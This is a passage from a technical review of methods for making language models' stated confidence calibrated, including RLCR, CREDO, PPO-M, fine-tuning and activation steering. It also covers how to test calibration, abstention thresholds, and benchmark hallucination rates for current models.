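Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually writes. Suppose a model states 95% in 99 responses out of 100 and 70% in the other one, and its answers are right 70% of the time. Honesty earns 0.0625 more per response, but the model rarely tries it. Wang and colleagues call the distribution of stated confidence before this training the "confidence prior". They prove that a basic training step changes the logit of each number in proportion to

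probability of the number × (its average reward − the model's average reward)

Here the push toward 70% is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0625, or about 0.0006. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.0156, about 25 times stronger. At the actual 1% rate, with eight responses per question, 92% of the groups would contain no 70%. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, which the proof leaves out. This may strengthen the push in groups that contain a 70%, but it can't create one in groups that don't.

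As Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics, ECE fell, but AUROC stayed flat and the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, in their results across eight mathematical benchmarks, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training, so their conclusion that the model only moves probability among a few dominant values is too strong.

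Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 responses are right, the target is 90% for the right ones and 40% for the wrong ones. The training set contains equal numbers of responses at each target level, so training covers the whole confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones.

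Adding this stage before RLCR lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematical benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of non-mathematical questions. AUROC and accuracy rose slightly on both. The fine-tuning stage isn't enough by itself, because it lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 on the non-mathematical questions even though it nearly halved ECE.

### A direct numerical readout

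Even with a varied starting distribution, reporting confidence as sampled text still has other problems, such as the variance and tied scores described earlier. Sampling also removes information that would be useful in training, because a reward measures how good one sampled number was but not how a small change to the network would have altered that number.

Fan and colleagues avoid these costs with a method called CREDO. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and compute the confidence from their probabilities after the answer:

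confidence = p(H) / (p(H) + p(L))

Token probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04 would give a confidence of 0.90. The calculation resembles P(True), except that training gives the two tokens their meaning. The confidence is a smooth function of the network's logits, so training can reduce its squared error directly while ordinary RLVR improves the answers. The target for the confidence mixes each response's result with the average result for the question, as in CalibSFT.

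On mathematics, CREDO's confidence scores had 372 usable thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR. Accuracy on the most confident 80% of answers was 96.2% with CREDO and 91.0% with RLCR. When the model was trained on programming and tested on mathematics, its expected calibration error was 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR.

Part of this advantage comes from CREDO giving more weight to responses whose result differs from the predicted confidence, which improved the answers themselves. Changing only the readout of a finished RLCR model, by averaging over its digit probabilities, raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.831 to 0.852 but left ECE almost unchanged (0.159 and 0.163), so the training has to change too. The application also needs token probabilities for every answer, and it must display the confidence number because the model doesn't write it in a form readers can understand.

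RLCR was less accurate than plain GRPO in these experiments, by 2.4 percentage points on mathematics and 2.8 on programming. Damani and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 points on HotpotQA, and Wang and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 on mathematics. The proof that honesty does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach.

### Repairing models trained on preferences

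RLCR needs answers that a program can check, which most training for chat assistants doesn't have. PPO-M, from Leng and colleagues, instead corrects the reward model's preference for confident wording. For every pair of responses in the preference data, it creates four versions by attaching a random high or low confidence to each response. The reward model learns to favor high confidence on the preferred response and low confidence on the rejected one. The corrected reward model replaces the original in PPO training, which used 20,480 prompts in the experiments. A quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for the model's confidence.

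PPO-M improved calibration modestly. With direct answers, the average ECE over six question sets was 0.41 for Llama 3 8B after ordinary PPO and 0.37 after PPO-M. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.40 after ordinary PPO and 0.33 after PPO-M. Average AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.56 for both models, barely above chance. Scores on two tests of general assistant ability changed little.

A likely reason is that the new loss specifies only which of two confidence levels should score higher. PPO-M removes some of the reward for expressing high confidence, but it doesn't reward the model for stating the true probability, such as 70% instead of 90%. A response that raters preferred may also still be wrong.

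Xiao and colleagues repair the probabilities of option letters instead. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning trains a preference-tuned model on 3,000 exam questions using the cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. They tested it on 2,000 similar questions and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions absent from the training data. These are the ECEs:

| Model | No repair | One temperature | Fine-tuning | No repair, ARC | One temperature, ARC | Fine-tuning, ARC |
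|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than a single temperature did on familiar questions, but on ARC-Challenge the single temperature was slightly better for two of them. The temperature baseline may also be weak. The temperatures that Jin and colleagues fitted to exam questions gave lower ECEs on the same four models, though their test questions may have differed. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points on familiar questions, which temperature scaling can't do.

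A second version also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for miscalibration. It raised the Tulu model's accuracy on familiar questions from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. That gain is surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no higher than with the simpler version, so the result needs checking.

### Teaching a model to report its own samples

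Training for faithfulness doesn't require correct answers, because the target comes from the model's own samples. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions at T = 1 without truncation. It gave each answer a hedge based on the share of the other nine that didn't contradict that answer, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% or "certain" above 90%. Another language model rewrote each answer to include its hedge, and the original model was trained on the rewritten answers.

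Training raised OLMo 2 13B's faithfulness (cMFG) from 0.52 to 0.78 on new questions from the same dataset, while a prompt asking for hedges reached only 0.58. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. A model that always said "50% sure" could score nearly as high on faithfulness, but the trained model used the whole range of hedges.

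The method's lowest hedge, "impossible", is too strong. The trained model applied it to its own answer on 34% of the questions, because the method uses the word for agreement of 10% or less. An answer that the other nine samples all contradict may be unlikely, but it is still possible. The method also teaches the model to call a wrong answer certain if it gives that answer repeatedly.

A similar attempt on a smaller model failed. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to each question were right. The target ranged from 5% when none were right to 95% when all were. Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the method and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

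This target depends on whether the samples are correct, not just whether they agree, so ten identical wrong answers get 5%. It therefore requires known answers and trains for correctness rather than faithfulness. The ten-sample score that Cacioli uses as an upper limit has an AUROC of 0.999 because it already includes whether the samples were right.

The plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on errors. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, most with a target confidence of 95%. After training, AUROC on held-out TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rule for such a result was to stop. The model had seen hardly any examples of low confidence, so it learned to report high confidence every time.

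In a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, Cacioli restored the excluded questions and AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The retrained model gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every question. The 5% answers were right 22% of the time and the 95% answers 77%, so its confidence ranked answers usefully but was badly calibrated. Replacing the two values with 22% and 77% would fix the calibration on similar questions. Accuracy still fell to 49.7%, so it isn't clear that the model learned to judge its original answers better.

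### Steering the stated confidence

Even before retraining, Gemma's internal state predicted correctness better than the retrained model's stated confidence did. A linear probe on a middle layer of the original model reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing any answers.

Miao and Ungar propose making the model's stated confidence match the estimate from such a probe. To build a steering vector, they ask the same question under 11 prompts that encourage different levels of confidence. They average the activations for reported confidence above 75%, subtract the average for reported confidence below 25%, and repeat this over many questions. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes its confidence raises the reported number, and subtracting it lowers the number.

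On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 48% without steering, 88% with strong positive steering and 18% with strong negative steering. A steering vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on three other datasets, though it moved Qwen2.5-7B's confidence by only about 10 points from one extreme to the other. Other conditions must have changed between the two experiments, because the unsteered averages differ. For example, Llama's average on TriviaQA was 24% in the second experiment instead of 48%.

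The full method takes two runs. In the first, the model solves the problem without steering, and the probe estimates its chance of success from its activations. In the second, the model states only its confidence, with enough steering to bring that number close to the probe's estimate. Keeping the runs separate matters because steering during a combined run reduced accuracy. Miao and Ungar report that the method improves calibration by a factor of four to seven.

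If the application can display a confidence number separately from the model's text, it could show the probe's estimate directly and skip the second run. Steering is useful only when the number has to appear in the text itself, and the right steering strength can be hard to find. In the instruction-tuned Llama, weak negative steering lowered average confidence from 88% to 86%, but doubling the strength lowered it to 39%.

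The estimate also has to stay calibrated on new questions. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe on the last layer of the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.10 on HotpotQA but 0.38 on the six other datasets, worse than RLCR's 0.21.

### Costs and coverage

| Method | What it repairs | What it needs | Tests away from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Calibration and ranking of stated confidence | Checkable answers and a full reinforcement learning run | Six other datasets |
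| CalibSFT before RLCR | The same, with more varied numbers | Also 50 graded responses per question and a fine-tuning stage | Eight other datasets |
| CREDO | Calibration and ranking of a separate number | Checkable answers, a full reinforcement learning run, and token probabilities in use | Between mathematics and programming |
| PPO-M | Calibration of stated confidence, slightly | Preference pairs, a corrected reward model and a PPO run | Six question sets, after training on general prompts |
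| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Calibration of option letters | 3,000 questions with answers and two GPUs | One other exam |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | Faithfulness | Questions without answers, about 15 GPU-hours to prepare the data and 2.5 to train | Two other sets of factual questions |
| Probe and steering | Calibration of stated confidence | Graded samples, access to activations and a second run per answer | Steering vector on three other datasets |

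For anyone with access to the weights, a probe is a sensible first test because fitting it takes little compute and leaves the answers unchanged. If it ranks answers well on new kinds of question, the application can show its estimate. Retraining is more worthwhile when the probe doesn't transfer or when the text has to express the uncertainty. If answers can be checked, RLCR after a varied fine-tuning stage is the best-supported method for stated confidence. Otherwise, fine-tuning on hedged answers can make the wording faithful to the model's uncertainty, but someone still has to check how often the answers worded as certain are right.

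## Testing whether a confidence report can be trusted in use

The accuracy of answers worded as certain depends on the whole system, including the prompt, the decoder and the kind of questions people ask. Developers rarely publish figures that could replace a test of that system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

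### A test plan

1. Fix and record the model version, reasoning level, full prompt, decoding settings and any fitted correction.
2. Draw questions at random from real use, and have people grade the answers without seeing the confidence scores.
3. Split the questions in two. Use one part to fit corrections and to choose the confidence below which the system withholds an answer. Keep the other part for the final test.
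4. Produce each answer and its confidence exactly as the deployed system does. Count replies that contain no usable answer or confidence instead of dropping them.
5. Compute accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, then the share of questions the system answers and its error rate on them. Do this separately for each language or subject that matters.
6. Repeat the test on the same questions at two or three other settings, such as temperatures of 0.7 and 0.5 if the system uses 1.0.
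7. Test again whenever anything recorded at the start changes.

Changing the decoding settings shows how much of the confidence comes from the decoder. Suppose a system displays a greedy answer and reports the share of samples that match it as its confidence. The sampling temperature doesn't affect the displayed answer, so accuracy stays the same. But in the earlier four-answer example, the leading answer's share would rise from 60% at T = 1 to 72% at 0.7 and 83% at 0.5. If confidence changes while accuracy doesn't, any threshold or correction is valid only for the settings used to fit it.

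If the answers change too, the evaluator should compare which ones are correct, question by question. When exactly one of two settings is correct on 50 of 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 1.4 percentage points either way. It would extend about 4 points if each setting had a separate set of 1,000 questions and accuracy were near 70%. If a hosted model's sampling settings are fixed, the evaluator can vary the prompt's wording and the reasoning level instead.

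A test result can go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). An application that always uses the newest version would have needed a new test by then.

### How many answers the test needs

Suppose 100 answers fall in the same confidence group and 70 of them are right. The standard error of that accuracy is

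√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, or about 9 percentage points. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so this group can't show that a stated 75% is too high. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 900 answers in the group.

High confidence is especially hard to check. Even if all 100 answers in a group are right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, because a system with that error rate would still get 100 in a row right about 5% of the time. Checking a claim of 99% confidence therefore takes several hundred answers given at that level.

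These errors don't cancel out in the ECE, because it averages the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy and ignores its direction. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE of about 0.07 on 200 questions, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.016 on 4,000. A difference of 0.02 between two systems tested on a few hundred questions is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated. Ten samples of one question don't count as ten questions, so an evaluator who estimates the uncertainty in the ECE by resampling should resample whole questions.

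### A near-zero ECE that sorts nothing

A constant score equal to the average accuracy has an ECE near zero, as in the first section, but it can't help a system decide which doubtful answers to withhold. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right. One reports 75% confidence every time. The other reports 95% for half of its answers and 55% for the rest, and both figures match its accuracy on those answers.

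| | Always 75% | 95% or 55% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.148 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Error rate after withholding the less confident half | 25% | 5% |

The first system gives every answer the same confidence score, so it can only choose at random which half to withhold, and its error rate stays at 25%. The second system withholds the half it scores as less confident, which lowers the error rate among the answers it shows to 5%, and it still shows 475 of its 750 right answers.

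Sampling error favors a constant confidence score, which assigns the average accuracy to every answer. On 1,000 new answers, its measured expected calibration error (ECE) would average about 0.01, because all the answers fall into one large group. A perfectly calibrated score spread over ten groups would average about 0.03. Choosing the system with the lowest ECE could therefore mean choosing one whose scores can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A fitted correction can also create this problem by pulling every score toward the average accuracy.

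### When the language changes

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested whether confidence remains reliable in another language. Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice exam questions in English and in professional translations into 16 African languages. In English, stated and token confidence were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token confidence. An evaluator who compared ECEs only in English would have missed this difference.

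Confidence also ranked answers less well in the African languages than in English, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.60 for token confidence and from 0.71 to 0.54 for stated confidence. Grimbly is cautious about the cause, because accuracy in the African languages was half as high and confidence ranks answers to hard questions poorly in English too. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.54. The gap nearly disappeared when the English set was limited to harder questions so that accuracy matched, but 54% to 91% of it remained when the comparison used questions of equal English difficulty.

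The practical effect is severe, whatever the cause. Grimbly calculated what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. The average was 7.6%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each explain about half of the shortfall from 100%. Grimbly also set the confidence threshold in hindsight, using the same answers on which it measured the 7.6%.

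Recalibrating each language separately cut the ECE of token confidence from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5%. For stated confidence, the ECE fell to 0.04 while the AUROC remained near chance, so the recalibrated scores were little more informative than a constant score. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 on the eight smaller models tested.

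The results give little reason to assume that larger models do better. In both Qwen series, the gap in ranking was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 or 8 billion, because the larger models improved much more in English.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A system can use its confidence to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns on average

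p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, set t = k/(1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty k for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. If abstaining also carries a deduction of h points, for example to account for the time of a person who takes over the question, the threshold falls to (k − h)/(1 + k). With a penalty of 9 and a deduction of 0.5, the threshold is 85% instead of 90%.

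Inflated confidence lowers the score under such a rule. At T = 0.5 with top-p 0.9, the leading answer in the four-answer example appears to have a probability of 85%, although it is right only 60% of the time. A system with a threshold of 75% would show it and earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, which is worse than abstaining every time.

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimizing models for these scores reinforces guessing, and that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the effect.

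"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the main benchmarks state a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. In the paper's terms, a model is "behaviorally calibrated" if it answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. (The September 2025 version gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

An evaluator can check this without asking for a confidence number by repeating the same questions and telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds 50%, then 75%, then 90%. Answers that the model gives at the 50% threshold but withholds at 75% should be right between 50% and 75% of the time. GPT-4o followed thresholds only loosely in the earlier abstention experiment, which is a reason to run this check before relying on such an instruction.

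The argument about incentives is sound, but it concerns the best strategy for a test. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, even though their developers face much the same benchmarks. The best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models have no search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline figure, the "hallucination rate", is

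incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong. A model that got 99% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives enough figures to work out how often three models were wrong across all questions. The last column applies the penalty for a 90% threshold. The calculated values are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

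| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Score per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | −91 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, so it would rank first if wrong answers carried no penalty. With a penalty of 1, as in the benchmark's own net score, Gemini 4 Carbon leads. Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Carbon only at a penalty of about 4, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 80%. The best model therefore depends on how serious a mistake is. The ranking could change if the prompt included this information, because the benchmark doesn't specify a confidence threshold and the models may have applied different ones.

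The rate measures a model's tendency to answer when it should have abstained, and it reveals little about calibration. The grading rules count a hedged wrong answer as incorrect, because "not attempted" covers only replies that give no answer. A model that wrote "probably 1987, but I'm not sure" would get no credit for the warning. A model that abstained from every question would get a perfect rate of 0%.

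Small differences in the rate are also uncertain. The current version has 3,000 questions and is run once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If a model gets 65% of them right, the rate is calculated from the other 1,050 or so, and its 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points.

An upgrade that improves a model's general ability can still make it more likely to guess. GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 50% in October 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index.
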